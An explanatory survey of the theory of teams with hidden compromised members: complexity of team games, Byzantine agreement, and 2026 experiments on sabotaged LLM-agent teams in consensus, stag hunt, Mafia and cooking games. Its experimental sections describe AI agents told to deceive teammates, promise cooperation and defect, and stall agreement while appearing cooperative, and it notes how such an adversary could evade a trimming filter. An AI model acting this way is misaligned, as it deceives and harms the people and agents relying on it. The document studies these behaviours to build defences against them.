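*The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides et al., June 2026) proves, as its main theorem, that computing an *ε*-approximate Nash equilibrium in games of two players against two is PPAD-complete, even when *ε* is inversely polynomial in the size of the input. Unless P equals PPAD, the fast approximation that works against one adversary is therefore impossible against two. The theorem applies to games in table form, and a companion theorem proves the same for polymatrix games. The paper leaves open how hard the problem is when the permitted error stays fixed, say at 1/100, as the game grows.

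The theorem also helps to explain an earlier finding that several natural learning algorithms fail to settle down in games of two against two.

A team with one hidden compromised member faces one adversary, who controls whichever member was picked at random. Two compromised members who can't pool what they know are more like the two-against-two case. However, hidden-role games are game trees, and only some results about tables carry over to trees. We can turn any table into a tree of about the same size by letting the players move in turn without seeing earlier moves, so a problem that is hard for tables is also hard for trees. But a fast method for tables may be too slow for trees, because converting a tree to a table can make it exponentially larger.

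### Equilibria in game trees

*On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2025) compares finding any equilibrium with finding a good one in game trees with perfect recall. For two players with arbitrary interests, finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, as it is for games written as tables. Deciding whether some equilibrium gives the players a total payoff above a chosen threshold is NP-complete.

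A mediator that privately recommends an action at each decision makes the first task easy. Some equilibrium with such recommendations can always be found in polynomial time, but the threshold question remains NP-complete. (Zhang and Sandholm's mediator avoids this hardness.)

The relevant results for loyal teams come from research on forgetful players, because a forgetful player is equivalent to a team with one member at each information set. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) considers equilibria among these members, meaning plans that no member can improve alone.

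*The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, September 2026) proves that finding an exact equilibrium can be hard even for a team with no adversary. Each member chooses 0 or 1, and each linked pair of members has a table of shared payoffs. In the corresponding game tree, nature draws a linked pair, and the two members choose without knowing which partner they have. The tree is only three moves deep, but finding an exact equilibrium is CLS-complete. Finding an equilibrium without randomness is PLS-complete, as Cai and Daskalakis showed in 2011.

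Approximation helps a loyal team here too. Tewolde and colleagues point out that a fast algorithm can find an equilibrium of this kind for a single forgetful player if the allowed error shrinks only as a fixed power of the tree's size. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* suggests gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts the probabilities in the direction that improves the payoff fastest. The problem becomes PPAD-complete when there are several forgetful players with different interests.

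In the following table, "moderate accuracy" means an error that shrinks as a fixed power of the game's size.

| Players | Form of the game | Some Nash equilibrium | The best one for the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two loyal members | Table | Fast | Fast |
| A loyal team | Tree | Fast to moderate accuracy, CLS-complete exactly | NP-hard |
| Two against one | Table | Fast to moderate accuracy, CLS-complete for tiny errors | NP-hard even to moderate accuracy |
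| Two against two | Table | PPAD-complete even to moderate accuracy | NP-hard even to moderate accuracy |

### Cooperation through punishment

Many teams work together repeatedly, which gives members a reason to cooperate that a single game doesn't. Suppose two agents can each check the other's work. Checking lowers the checker's payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 3. In a single round, neither has a reason to check, so both get 0. If they repeat the game forever, each can check until the other fails to, and then never check again. An agent that keeps cooperating gets 2 in every round, while one that stops gets 3 once and nothing afterward. Cooperating is at least as good as stopping if each round matters to the agents at least a third as much as the one before.

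Game theorists call the general version of this idea the folk theorem. Roughly, patient players can sustain in equilibrium any average payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the others could force on that player. This allows many equilibria, and Littman and Stone showed in 2005 that one is easy to find when there are two players.

With three players, two have to punish the third, and finding the harshest punishment means solving the two-against-one problem from the coloring game. Borgs and colleagues proved that the players can't generally avoid this difficulty by choosing a different equilibrium. Finding any equilibrium of a repeated game with three or more players is PPAD-complete under randomized reductions, so a fast algorithm for this task would give a fast randomized algorithm for every problem in PPAD. This holds even for approximate equilibria and when every payoff is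 −1, 0 or 1.

Their proof starts with an arbitrary two-player game and adds a bystander, called the kibitzer. In each round, the kibitzer names one player and an alternative action without seeing the moves. If that action would have earned the player 3 more in the original game, the player pays the kibitzer 3. If it would have earned 3 less, the kibitzer pays the player 3. Nobody receives anything else.

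Each player can avoid losing on average by choosing a best reply to the other player's strategy. The kibitzer can avoid losing on average by always naming the first player and choosing the alternative action with the same probabilities as that player. Since the payments cancel out, everyone must average 0 in equilibrium. But if the two players ever departed from an equilibrium of the original game, the kibitzer could profit in that round and avoid losing from then on. They must therefore play an equilibrium of the original game in every round, so repetition doesn't make finding one any easier.

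Halpern and colleagues accept the proof but question what it implies for real players. Borgs and colleagues let a player deviate in ways no practical computer could work out, and they assume players can't carry private information from one round to the next. If players have limited computing power and some memory, they can use encryption to share a secret random draw for their punishments, as described earlier. This removes the obstacle in the coloring game, where the punishers had to randomize separately. The harshest punishment with a shared draw is the solution to a linear program.

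Their algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time when the number of players and the range of payoffs are fixed and the players are patient enough. It first solves another linear program to find a correlated equilibrium, in which players follow recommendations drawn from a common source. It then replaces the random recommendations with a fixed sequence of moves that gives nearly the same average payoffs.

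A threat to punish someone forever may not be believable, because punishing can also hurt the punishers. Halpern and colleagues therefore give a second version in which the punishment lasts for a limited number of rounds before cooperation resumes. The players also replace their encryption keys regularly, so an opponent who happens to know one can't exploit it for long.

### What an equilibrium leaves out

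The coin game showed that an equilibrium can be worse than the best plan, and the gap can be arbitrarily large. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, two members score a large number *λ* if both go left, 1 if both go right, and 0 if they split up. Both going right is an equilibrium no matter how large *λ* is.

How well an equilibrium protects the loyal members depends on what the model assumes about the compromised one. If there is a single adversary whose payoff is exactly the opposite of the team's, the loyal members can play their part of any equilibrium and be guaranteed at least that equilibrium's payoff, however low it is. The guarantee can fail if the adversary's real payoffs differ from those in the model.

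The stag hunt, for instance, assumes that everyone prefers 10 to 3. A compromised member that ignores its own payoff may choose Hare every time, as the one in El Mir and colleagues' experiments does, and every loyal member who sticks to Stag then earns 0. The equilibrium in which everyone chooses Hare pays only 3, but it pays each loyal member 3 whatever the others do. (Some stronger kinds of equilibrium do allow for members who act against their own interests.)

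Punishment does not deter a compromised member either. If one of two agents that check each other's work wants the work to fail, it will refuse to check from the start. The loyal agent is then supposed to punish it by never checking again, which leaves the saboteur's errors in place.

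## Can a team be made reliable without computing an equilibrium?

The hardness results apply to finding a good plan for an arbitrary game. The designer of a team of agents writes the rules, so they need only one set of rules under which a simple strategy works, rather than a method that solves every game. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, call this designing a mechanism, which is a game together with a strategy that the designer recommends to each player.

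In the coin game, B can guarantee only 0.9 when A is compromised with probability 1/10. If the designer instead lets three agents see the coin, and at most one of them is compromised, B can call whatever at least two of them report and always be right. Nobody has to search through joint plans to find this rule. But it requires two extra agents to repeat A's work, and it can fail if more than one of the three is compromised.

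This is enough when B alone acts on the reports. When several agents act, the loyal ones also need to act on the same information, and a compromised member can prevent that by telling each of them something different.

### Byzantine agreement

Pease, Shostak and Lamport studied this problem in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) for computers that each hold a private value, such as a clock time or a sensor reading, and send messages to one recipient at a time. They wanted a procedure that gives every loyal member the same list of values, with one entry for each member. A loyal member's entry must be its actual value, but a faulty member's entry can be anything, as long as it is the same in every loyal member's list. The procedure doesn't have to reveal who is faulty.

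*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) recast this as a story about an army in which a commander sends an order to several lieutenants. All the loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent. Repeating the procedure with each member in turn as commander produces the full list. Engineers now call a component "Byzantine" if it may behave in any way.

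If one of three members may be a traitor, the team can't guarantee both that loyal lieutenants obey a loyal commander and that they act alike. Suppose lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, while lieutenant 2 reports having heard "retreat". If lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal, so lieutenant 1 must attack. But the commander could also be the traitor and have sent the lieutenants different orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so it must attack in both. By the same reasoning, lieutenant 2 must retreat if the commander told it to. So when the commander is the traitor, one loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats.

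Pease and colleagues proved that three processors can't tolerate a faulty one, however many rounds of messages they exchange. Before that, people generally assumed they could. Settling for approximate agreement doesn't help. Lamport and colleagues show that three generals can't guarantee to attack within ten minutes of one another if one is a traitor.

With four members, one extra round of messages is enough. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, and each lieutenant tells the other two what it heard. Each then follows the majority of the three orders it has, or retreats if there is no majority. If the commander is loyal, each loyal lieutenant gets the true order from both the commander and the other loyal lieutenant, so the true order has a majority whatever the traitor says. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants relay honestly, so they all have the same three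 orders and make the same choice.

In general, a team needs at least 3*m* + 1 members to tolerate *m* traitors. If 3*m* members were enough, three generals could tolerate one traitor by each playing the parts of up to *m* members, which is impossible. The method of Lamport and colleagues takes *m* + 1 rounds. Sending one order takes 9 messages in a team of four, and 156 in a team of seven that must tolerate two traitors. The same procedure can stand in for a broadcast channel, so a team without one can replace a mediator only if fewer than a third of its members are compromised.

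The argument about three members depends on lieutenant 2 being able to misquote the commander. With digital signatures, a traitor can still lie about its own value or refuse to pass messages on, but it can't alter what someone else has signed. Lieutenant 2 therefore has to show a signed order to claim that the commander said "retreat". If the lieutenants see two conflicting signed orders, they know that the commander is a traitor and follow a rule fixed in advance, such as retreating. Pease and colleagues prove that with signatures, the loyal members can agree however many traitors there are. If the team then votes on the values in the list, the loyal members still need to be a majority.

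### Agreeing on the wrong thing

Lamport and colleagues also want to stop a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they decline to define "bad". They suggest a majority vote, which traitors can swing only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, "in which case neither decision could be called bad".

That is reasonable for generals choosing between two defensible plans, but less so for agents deciding whether a program has a bug. Suppose a team of seven has two compromised members, and three of the five loyal agents find the bug while two miss it. If both compromised agents vote that there is no bug, the team agrees on the wrong answer by four votes to three.

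Agreement also can't correct a report that nobody else can check. If only A sees the coin, the procedure ensures that all the loyal members hear the same thing from A, but A may still be lying.

In the matching game, agreement hurts the team. If the four loyal members agree on a bit, the compromised member learns it and picks the other one, so the team scores 0 instead of the 1/6 it could guarantee.

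### Members with interests of their own

Loyal generals follow instructions even when doing so harms them. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, consider teams in which most members pursue their own interests and a few may do anything.

They call a joint plan *k*-resilient if no group of up to *k* members can make any of its own members better off by changing strategies together. A plan is *t*-immune if no group of up to *t* members can make anybody else worse off. In symbols, if *σ* is the plan and a group *T* switches to strategies *τ*, every member *i* outside *T* must still have

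*u*ᵢ(*τ* for *T*, *σ* for the rest) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*σ* for everyone).

A (*k*, *t*)-robust plan is *t*-immune and stays *k*-resilient no matter what *t* other members do, even if the two groups share all their information. A Nash equilibrium is a (1, 0)-robust plan.

The four-player stag hunt shows how resilience and immunity differ. No coalition can gain by leaving the all-Stag plan, because each player already gets the highest possible payoff. But a single saboteur can lower the other players' payoffs, so the plan isn't even 1-immune. The all-Hare plan is immune to any number of saboteurs. It is also 3-resilient, because players can gain by switching to Stag only if all four switch. Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern (2011), in a review also called *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, illustrate the difference with a bargaining game that has the same structure.

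A designer can sometimes choose rules that make cooperation worthwhile. In an example from Abraham and colleagues, several members each hold a share of a secret. Each wants to learn the secret but might prefer that the others didn't, so each is tempted to collect the others' shares and withhold its own. The protocol deals new shares in every round. With probability *α* they contain the real secret, and otherwise they combine into an obvious dummy. If a member withholds its share in a dummy round, the others stop for good and nobody learns the secret. Suppose learning the secret alone is worth 2, learning it along with everyone else is worth 1, and not learning it is worth 0. Withholding then yields at most 2*α* on average, while sharing yields 1, so sharing is at least as good as long as *α* is no more than 1/2.

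Team members can often reproduce a mediator's robust equilibrium by talking among themselves. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* shows how large the team must be to do this and proves that smaller teams can't always do it.

| What the members have | Number of members | Smallest team for *k* = 1, *t* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages only | more than 3*k* + 3*t* | 7 |
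| Private messages, known payoffs and a way to punish | more than 2*k* + 3*t* | 6 |
| Private messages and a broadcast channel | more than 2*k* + 2*t* | 5 |
| Encryption, with limited computing power | more than *k* + 3*t* | 5 |
| Encryption and a trusted directory of public keys | more than *k* + *t* | 3 |

The last three rows allow a small error. The threat of punishment reduces the multiple of *k* from three to two but leaves the multiple of *t* unchanged, which makes sense because punishment doesn't deter a saboteur.

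These theorems assume that a mediator can achieve a robust equilibrium. Someone still has to find that equilibrium, and one may not exist. Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern show that no useful protocol can be (1, 1)-robust if sending a message lowers the sender's payoff at all, however large the team is. Suppose the first message goes from A to B. If B is a member that never communicates, A gains by departing from the protocol and not sending the message, because the result would be the same.

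Language-model agents use computing time to send messages, but a designer who controls the loyal agents can instruct them to follow the protocol anyway. Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern note that many people follow protocols without being told to, such as BitTorrent users who keep sharing a file after downloading it.

### Protocols for language-model agents

Some earlier fault-tolerant systems for language models had a leader propose an answer and the other agents vote on it. A run of bad leaders can delay such a team, and a mediocre answer can win the vote even when another agent has a better one. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, instead have worker agents answer the question separately, without a leader, and evaluator agents score every answer on five criteria. Software then finds the geometric median of each answer's scores, the point with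 the smallest total distance to all of them. It works much like an ordinary median. If three honest evaluators give an answer 80 and two dishonest ones give it 0, the average falls to 48 but the median stays at 80.

Jo and Park's system got 71 of 100 multiple-choice questions right, compared with 64 and 50 for two kinds of leader-based voting. They didn't run the leader-based systems, but assumed that the leader would always propose the lowest-ranked answer that could still win the vote. This assumption favors their own method.

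In a test on a single question, Jo and Park started with eight honest evaluators and added dishonest ones. The system chose an honest worker's answer until they added the seventh dishonest evaluator. It then chose the dishonest worker's answer, though honest evaluators still outnumbered dishonest ones eight to seven. Dishonest scores can shift the result more when honest evaluators disagree widely. Honest evaluators can also be wrong. With one dishonest evaluator among nine, the combined scores ranked an incorrect answer above two correct ones.

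Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, let each agent decide which neighbors to trust. They compare their method with an earlier one that relies on agents' stated confidence, which a compromised agent can exploit by always claiming full confidence. In the new method, an agent scores its own answer and each neighbor's from 0 to 1. It then discards up to *F* of the lowest-scoring neighbors, but only those that score below its own answer. If *F* is 3, an agent that gives itself 0.8 and its neighbors 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 discards the last three. It then reconsiders its answer using those of the remaining neighbors, and the process repeats.

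*F* is the largest number of unreliable neighbors that any reliable agent may have. The agents' network must be (*F* + 1)-robust, but it doesn't have to link every pair of agents directly. In an (*F* + 1)-robust network, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with *F* + 1 or more neighbors outside that group. Even if every agent ignores *F* of its neighbors, the team can't split into groups that never hear from one another. A fully connected team of seven is 4-robust, so it meets the condition for *F* = 3.

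Byzantine agreement without signatures tolerates only two traitors among seven. Lee and colleagues can tolerate three unreliable agents because their guarantee is weaker. They prove that an agent keeps only neighbors it scores at least as high as the reliable agent it scores lowest. They don't prove that the agents will agree or that their answers will be right.

The table gives honest agents' accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems before and after six rounds of discussion, in fully connected teams of seven. The first two teams each have four strong agents, two weaker ones and one adversary. The third has four agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and three adversaries.

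| Problems | Honest agents | Trusting reported confidence | Scoring neighbors themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Strong | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| MATH-500 | Weak | 44% → 47% | 42% → 55% |
| AIME 2025 | Strong | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| AIME 2025 | Weak | 62% → 0% | 67% → 72% |
| HMMT-25 | Strong | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

The new method prevents the collapse, but strong agents often gain nothing from the discussion. In the third test, they solved every problem on their own and would have done better to ignore the other agents. A team of seven also needs 91 language model calls per problem, compared with 7 if the agents work alone.

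The attack was also simple, with each adversary repeating a weak model's answer to an unrelated question. A capable agent should find such an answer easy to reject, and a plausible but mistaken proof would be a harder test. Lee and colleagues also warn that an overconfident agent may give correct neighbors low scores, discard them and stay wrong.

### Do the classical guarantees carry over?

Lamport and colleagues assume that loyal generals follow the algorithm exactly. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) point out in *Can AI Agents Agree?* that it is unclear how guarantees for deterministic algorithms carry over to language models, whose output can vary at random.

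A designer can avoid much of this problem by having ordinary software run the protocol. The software signs, relays and counts the messages, while the language model only supplies its agent's answer. A random or mistaken answer doesn't prevent agreement, because the classical theorems allow members to hold any values. The answers need a standard form, such as a number or a letter, so the software can tell whether two match.

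The agreed answer then has some probability of being correct. Suppose that one of seven agents is compromised and each of the other six is right 80 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least four of the six are right, which is enough to win a majority vote, is about 90 percent. If all six always make the same mistakes, the chance is 80 percent, the same as for a single loyal agent.

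Lee and colleagues want correct answers as well as protection from adversaries, so they count both adversaries and mistaken honest agents toward *F*. In most of their tests, two weak agents and one adversary use up the whole allowance of three.

The assumption that the number of traitors has a known limit is harder to avoid. Someone has to choose *m* or *F* before the team starts work, and if there are more traitors than that, loyal members may act on different information without noticing. Chu also describes attacks that spread from one agent to the next, which can push the number past any limit. A designer can choose a higher limit, but tolerating each additional traitor requires three more members, or two more if the members sign their messages and decide by majority vote. The extra members help little if they all fail together.

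## What do language-model teams do when a member is compromised?

In a Byzantine agreement protocol, ordinary software can handle the agreement while the language models only supply answers. In 2026, several research groups had the models do both. They explained the rules of a game to a team of agents, let the agents talk, and recorded how the loyal ones coped when a member worked against them. The agents received no joint plan, so they had to form any plan in conversation, which a compromised member could usually read in full.

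### Agreeing on a number

In the experiment by Berdoz and colleagues, each agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the team has to settle on one of these numbers. In every round, each agent proposes a number, gives a public reason for it, and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of all the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The team succeeds if every loyal agent then holds the same number and a loyal agent started with it. No agent has any reason to prefer one number to another.

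The agents ran on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. In 600 runs with no compromised agent, 41.6 percent succeeded. The larger model succeeded in 67.4 percent of its runs and the smaller one in 15.8 percent. The success rate fell with team size, from 46.6 percent for four agents to 33.3 percent for sixteen.

Even when no agents were malicious, the larger model succeeded 75.4 percent of the time with instructions that ruled out malicious agents, but only 59.1 percent of the time with instructions that warned there might be some. Berdoz and colleagues describe the first version as not mentioning malicious agents, but the prompt they print explicitly rules them out. Some of the difference may therefore come from this reassurance rather than from the warning.

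They then added between one and four compromised agents, instructed to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative, to a group of eight loyal agents running the larger model. Even one compromised agent sharply reduced the success rate. The loyal agents rarely stopped on a wrong number or on different numbers. Most failures were stalemates in which time ran out.

The rules partly explain this. With three or four compromised agents, stopping takes eight votes and there are only eight loyal agents, so a single doubtful one can keep the game going unless a compromised agent votes to stop. The loyal agents' instructions also state that to win, "ALL agents must propose the SAME value", although the winning condition further down mentions only the loyal ones. An agent that took the first line literally would wait for the compromised agents to agree too.

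The game would be easy if the agents agreed on a rule in advance. For example, everyone could adopt the opening number of the first agent on the list to propose one, and then vote to stop. The compromised agents in this experiment have to send everyone the same message, so all the loyal agents would adopt the same number, and their eight votes would be enough to end the game. If the first agent were compromised, the number they agreed on might not count as valid. Every starting number is an equally good equilibrium, and the agents had difficulty choosing one together.

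*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) removed the vote on stopping, and teams still failed. The experiments used fifteen loyal agents running an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, and counted a run as successful if all fifteen held the same number at the end. In one set of tests, teams succeeded in seven of ten runs with no compromised agents, one of ten with two compromised agents, and three of ten with four. A classical algorithm would guarantee agreement in all of these cases.

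They then added a filter from control theory. Before each agent saw the latest proposals, a program sorted them and removed as many from each end of the list as there were compromised agents. With two compromised agents, the list 0, 18, 20, 21, 23, 25 and 50 would be cut to 20, 21 and 23. With the filter, every run in that set of tests succeeded. The filter also helped when no agent was compromised, raising the success rate from 60 to 100 percent in another set of ten runs.

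The compromised agents' values were easy to filter out because the agents had orders to push toward 0 or 50 and didn't know that anyone was discarding extreme values. Anand and Pappas warn that an adversary could evade the filter by proposing numbers inside the loyal agents' range. Still, a lack of computing power clearly didn't cause the loyal agents' original failure, since sorting a short list was enough to correct it.

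### Promising Stag and playing Hare

El Mir and colleagues studied a compromised member that lies about what it will play. In their version of the stag hunt, four agents running different models play five rounds. Before each round, every agent broadcasts one word. In the main experiment, a fixed script replaces one randomly chosen agent. The script always broadcasts "stag" and then plays Hare.

The hunt needs all four players, so the rate of successful cooperation is zero by construction. The table therefore shows how often the loyal members keep choosing Stag, as a percentage of their choices in 20 games per row.

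| Compromised members | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 91 | 86 | 86 | 85 |
| One, always plays Hare | 98 | 43 | 43 | 27 | 38 |
| Two, always play Hare | 100 | 23 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| One, plays Hare half the time | 97 | 62 | 50 | 48 | 48 |

Most of the fall from 98 to 43 percent was a sensible response to the payoffs rather than a breakdown of cooperation. El Mir and colleagues told the agents that their sole objective was to maximize their own score. Once a teammate has shown that it will play Hare, Stag earns nothing and Hare earns 3. The agents that kept choosing Stag did badly, and they lowered the loyal members' average to 1.5 per round, half of what each could have guaranteed by playing Hare.

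The last row shows a worse failure. When the compromised member plays Hare half the time, the three loyal members would average 5 per round by always choosing Stag. They actually averaged about 2.4, less than they would have earned by always playing Hare. To do better, each loyal member would have needed to guess the compromised member's habits from a few rounds and trust the other two to stay with Stag.

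The models reacted very differently. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to Hare for good after the first broken promise and averaged 2.42 per round. Qwen and Llama usually kept returning to Stag and averaged 0.45. After being exploited for four rounds, one Qwen agent took the group's cooperative words as a sign of growing trust.

El Mir and colleagues describe these reactions as stable types, but the evidence is mixed. GPT-4o switched permanently to Hare in all 27 of its games in teams of four, sometimes from the first round, but in only 10 of 27 in teams of five and six. A model family's behavior in one game may also be a poor guide to its behavior in another. In a game from *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents decide how many tokens to contribute to their group. Without communication, Claude cooperated 100 percent of the time, DeepSeek 64 percent, and Qwen,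 the most persistent cooperator in the stag hunt, 0 percent.

El Mir and colleagues also limited which messages agents could see in teams with no compromised member. When they told the agents about the limits, all four chose Stag in 5 percent of rounds if each could see only its two neighbors' messages, and never if everyone could see only a central agent's messages. When they hid messages without telling the agents, all four chose Stag in 100 percent of rounds with the neighbor limit and 80 percent with the central-agent limit. They conclude that agents become suspicious when they know something is hidden.

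That may be right, but the prompts also differed in other ways. The version that disclosed the limits told agents to consider what unseen players might have said and asked, "Is it safe to cooperate?" The other version did not give the number of players, and it hid the unseen players' past actions as well as their words. Even when everyone could see every message, cooperation was 70 percent with the first style of prompt and 100 percent with the second. As in the number game, wording that invites suspicion can harm a team even when nobody is compromised.

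Loyal members chose Stag only 13 percent of the time when the saboteur was the central agent, compared with 28 percent when the saboteur was at the edge. A loyal agent at the center can also harm the team if it believes false reports. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) tested teams of language-model defenders guarding a perimeter. Falsified reports raised the breach rate by 12 percentage points for a team with a commander, while the rate for a team that decided by consensus changed by at most 5 points under any condition tested. These estimates are rough, and the commander's largest loss, 18 points under limited radio range, had a margin of error from 1 to 36.

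### What chance would do in Mafia

The number game and the stag hunt show whether a team succeeds, but not how well its members identify a traitor. Mafia allows a more precise test because mathematicians have worked out exactly what would happen if the players had no idea who was who.

The simplest version has daily votes and nightly eliminations but no detective or other special roles. Voting comes first, the role of anyone voted out becomes public, and the mafiosi win once they outnumber the villagers (also called citizens).

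Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, assumes that each daytime vote eliminates a random player. If *m* of the *n* survivors are mafiosi, the vote hits one of them with probability *m*/*n*. A day and a night together remove two players, so the mafia's chance of winning is

*w*(*n*, *m*) = ((*n* − *m*)/*n*) × *w*(*n* − 2, *m*) + (*m*/*n*) × *w*(*n* − 2, *m* − 1).

With four players and one mafioso, for instance, the mafioso survives the first vote with probability 3/4. The mafioso then eliminates a citizen, leaving two players and a tied vote, which the mafioso survives half the time. The mafia therefore wins with probability 3/8. With 16 players and three mafiosi, the same calculation gives the mafia a 57.6 percent chance of winning.

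Adding a citizen can hurt the citizens' chances. With one mafioso, going from four players to five raises the mafia's chance of winning from 3/8 to 8/15, because the last vote is then among three players instead of two and the mafioso is more likely to survive it.

Random elimination is also the best that the citizens can guarantee. *Mafia* (Braverman, Etesami and Mossel, 2008) describes a way to achieve it. All the players announce a number from 0 to *n* − 1 at the same moment. They add up the numbers, divide the total by *n*, and use the remainder to pick someone. All the citizens vote for that person, and the mafiosi can't stop them as long as the citizens are a majority. The choice is random if at least one player picks its number at random.

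No plan can guarantee more, because the mafiosi can talk and vote exactly as citizens would until they have a majority, which makes each daytime vote no better than a random draw. The result fits Carminati and colleagues' account of public talk, in which an adversary that knows the team's plan can imitate a loyal member. It also shows that a game with public messages can be easy to solve, even though the general problem is NP-hard.

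The players must announce their numbers simultaneously. Suppose four players speak in turn and the first three say 2, 3 and 2. If the fourth says 0, the total is 7, the remainder is 3, and the rule picks player 4. If player 4 is a mafioso, it can say 1 instead, which makes the remainder 0 and picks player 1.

A team can still do better than chance if its opponents play worse than the theory assumes. Migdał notes that real players give themselves away, and language models might too.

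### What talk did in Mafia

In *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies*, Huang and Xiao (2026) analyzed 7,416 games of this kind, each played by 8 to 100 agents running Claude Haiku 4.5. After each game, every agent rewrote its private strategy notes and passed them to an agent in the next game, for up to 60 games in a row.

Huang and Xiao compared three arrangements, in which the agents made their daily statements simultaneously, spoke one at a time, or said nothing before voting. Most comparisons used the same role assignments, so that luck in assigning roles didn't favor one arrangement. For each vote, they compared the result with the exact probability that eliminating a player at random would have removed a mafioso.

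Huang and Xiao compared the three arrangements in nine combinations of group size and number of mafiosi, and simultaneous statements beat silence in all of them. The statements multiplied the odds of eliminating a mafioso by about 1.4 to 2.9. Such small improvements add up over a long game. With 46 players and five mafiosi, the citizens won 70 percent of games with simultaneous statements and 29 percent in silence. With 16 players, the two sides are evenly matched at about 2.6 mafiosi when elimination is random and about 3.7 when the citizens talk.

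The silent groups never did clearly better than chance, and did worse than chance in six of the nine settings. Without statements, they couldn't make a joint random draw, so Braverman and colleagues' guarantee didn't apply to them. The mafiosi could still influence later votes through the published voting record and their choice of victims.

Speaking in turn removed most of the advantage of talking. It did worse than simultaneous statements in seven of the nine settings and better than silence in only three. According to the theory, order might matter because a mafioso who speaks late can react to what others have said. On the first day of these games, mafiosi claimed to be citizens 2 percent of the time if nobody had yet made that claim, but 39 percent after hearing it three times.

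The group also voted out the first speaker, usually a citizen, 1.66 times as often as it would have if speaking order made no difference. Near-unanimous votes were about equally common whether agents spoke in turn or simultaneously. These votes targeted mafiosi 2.53 times as often as chance when statements were simultaneous, but only 1.08 times as often when agents spoke in turn. Agreement among agents that had heard one another was therefore much weaker evidence that the target was a mafioso.

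Much of the citizens' early success came from the model's tendency not to claim to be a citizen when it played a mafioso. In the first games with simultaneous statements, 91 percent of citizens' opening statements included that claim, compared with 30 percent of mafiosi's. The first day's vote eliminated a mafioso in 13 of 23 games, while a random vote would have done so in about four. An adversary that followed the theory would have made the same claim as everyone else.

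The citizens mostly stopped claiming to be citizens. The share who made the claim fell to 21 percent within two or three games and later settled at about 13 percent, while the share of mafiosi who made it fell below 1 percent. A player who still made the claim was almost certainly telling the truth, but so few did that silence no longer meant much, and the accuracy of the first vote fell from 3 times chance to 1.2 times.

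The agents' notes carried this change from game to game. To test the notes' value, Huang and Xiao gave new groups of 16 agents either blank notes or notes inherited through 60 games, with the same roles and no further learning. The groups with blank notes won 31 of 40 games. Groups did worse with each of the six sets of inherited notes, and clearly worse with five of them. The main estimates of the drop are as large as the blank-note groups' whole advantage over chance. The notes' content may not explain the whole drop, because Huang and Xiao can't rule out that any long set of notes makes agents less likely to state their role.

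In groups of 70 players, the statements no longer fit in the model's memory, so each agent read a random sample of 8 or 12 per day. Groups that read 8 statements voted less accurately than silent groups and won 10 of 40 games, compared with 16 for the silent groups. Groups that read 12 also had a lower estimated accuracy than the silent groups but won 18 games. At 46 players, the same limited talk seemed to help slightly. Each result at 70 players comes from a single chain of 40 games, so this is one of the weaker findings.

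Huang and Xiao also tried a version with 26 players in which one citizen was a detective who learned a player's true role each night. Braverman and colleagues had calculated that a mafia whose size is proportional to the square root of the population has a fair chance of winning without a detective in the game, but needs a fixed share of the population against even one. Yet Huang and Xiao's citizens won 65 percent of games with a detective and 61 percent without, a difference too small to be sure of.

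In the theoretical game, the detective can send secure private messages and the players can vote anonymously. But Huang and Xiao's detective could share its findings only in public. When detectives announced themselves, the mafia eliminated them the next night in 40 of 46 cases. This is the clearest example in these experiments of what a team loses when all its messages are public.

### A misaligned cook

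Mafia players know that traitors are present and can vote them out, but members of a working team may have no warning and may be unable to remove a teammate who causes trouble. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) tested this with a video game in which four agents have three minutes to chop, cook and serve as many soups as they can. The agents act and chat at the same time. They ran on GPT-5.4-mini in all 720 episodes of the main experiment.

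One agent, Player 2, had a hidden instruction to misbehave in one of three ways. The "Reneger" promised to do one thing and did another. The "Misallocator" did useful work that belonged to its teammates and got in their way. The "Disruptor" left ingredients in inconvenient places. In each case, Player 2 departed from normal behavior in about 30 percent of the relevant steps. The other agents could not change Player 2's actions by talking to it, so they could recover only by rearranging their own work.

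Heo and colleagues checked whether any of the team's messages directed a correction at Player 2, whether the same message also described what was wrong, and whether it also told Player 2 what to do. The table gives the percentage of episodes with at least one such message, for teams under ordinary instructions.

| Player 2's habit | Average soups | Correction aimed at Player 2 | With a description of the problem | With an instruction as well |
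|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | – | – | – |
| Reneger | 6.0 | 90 | 61 | 12 |
| Misallocator | 6.3 | 88 | 54 | 20 |
| Disruptor | 4.7 | 97 | 31 | 13 |

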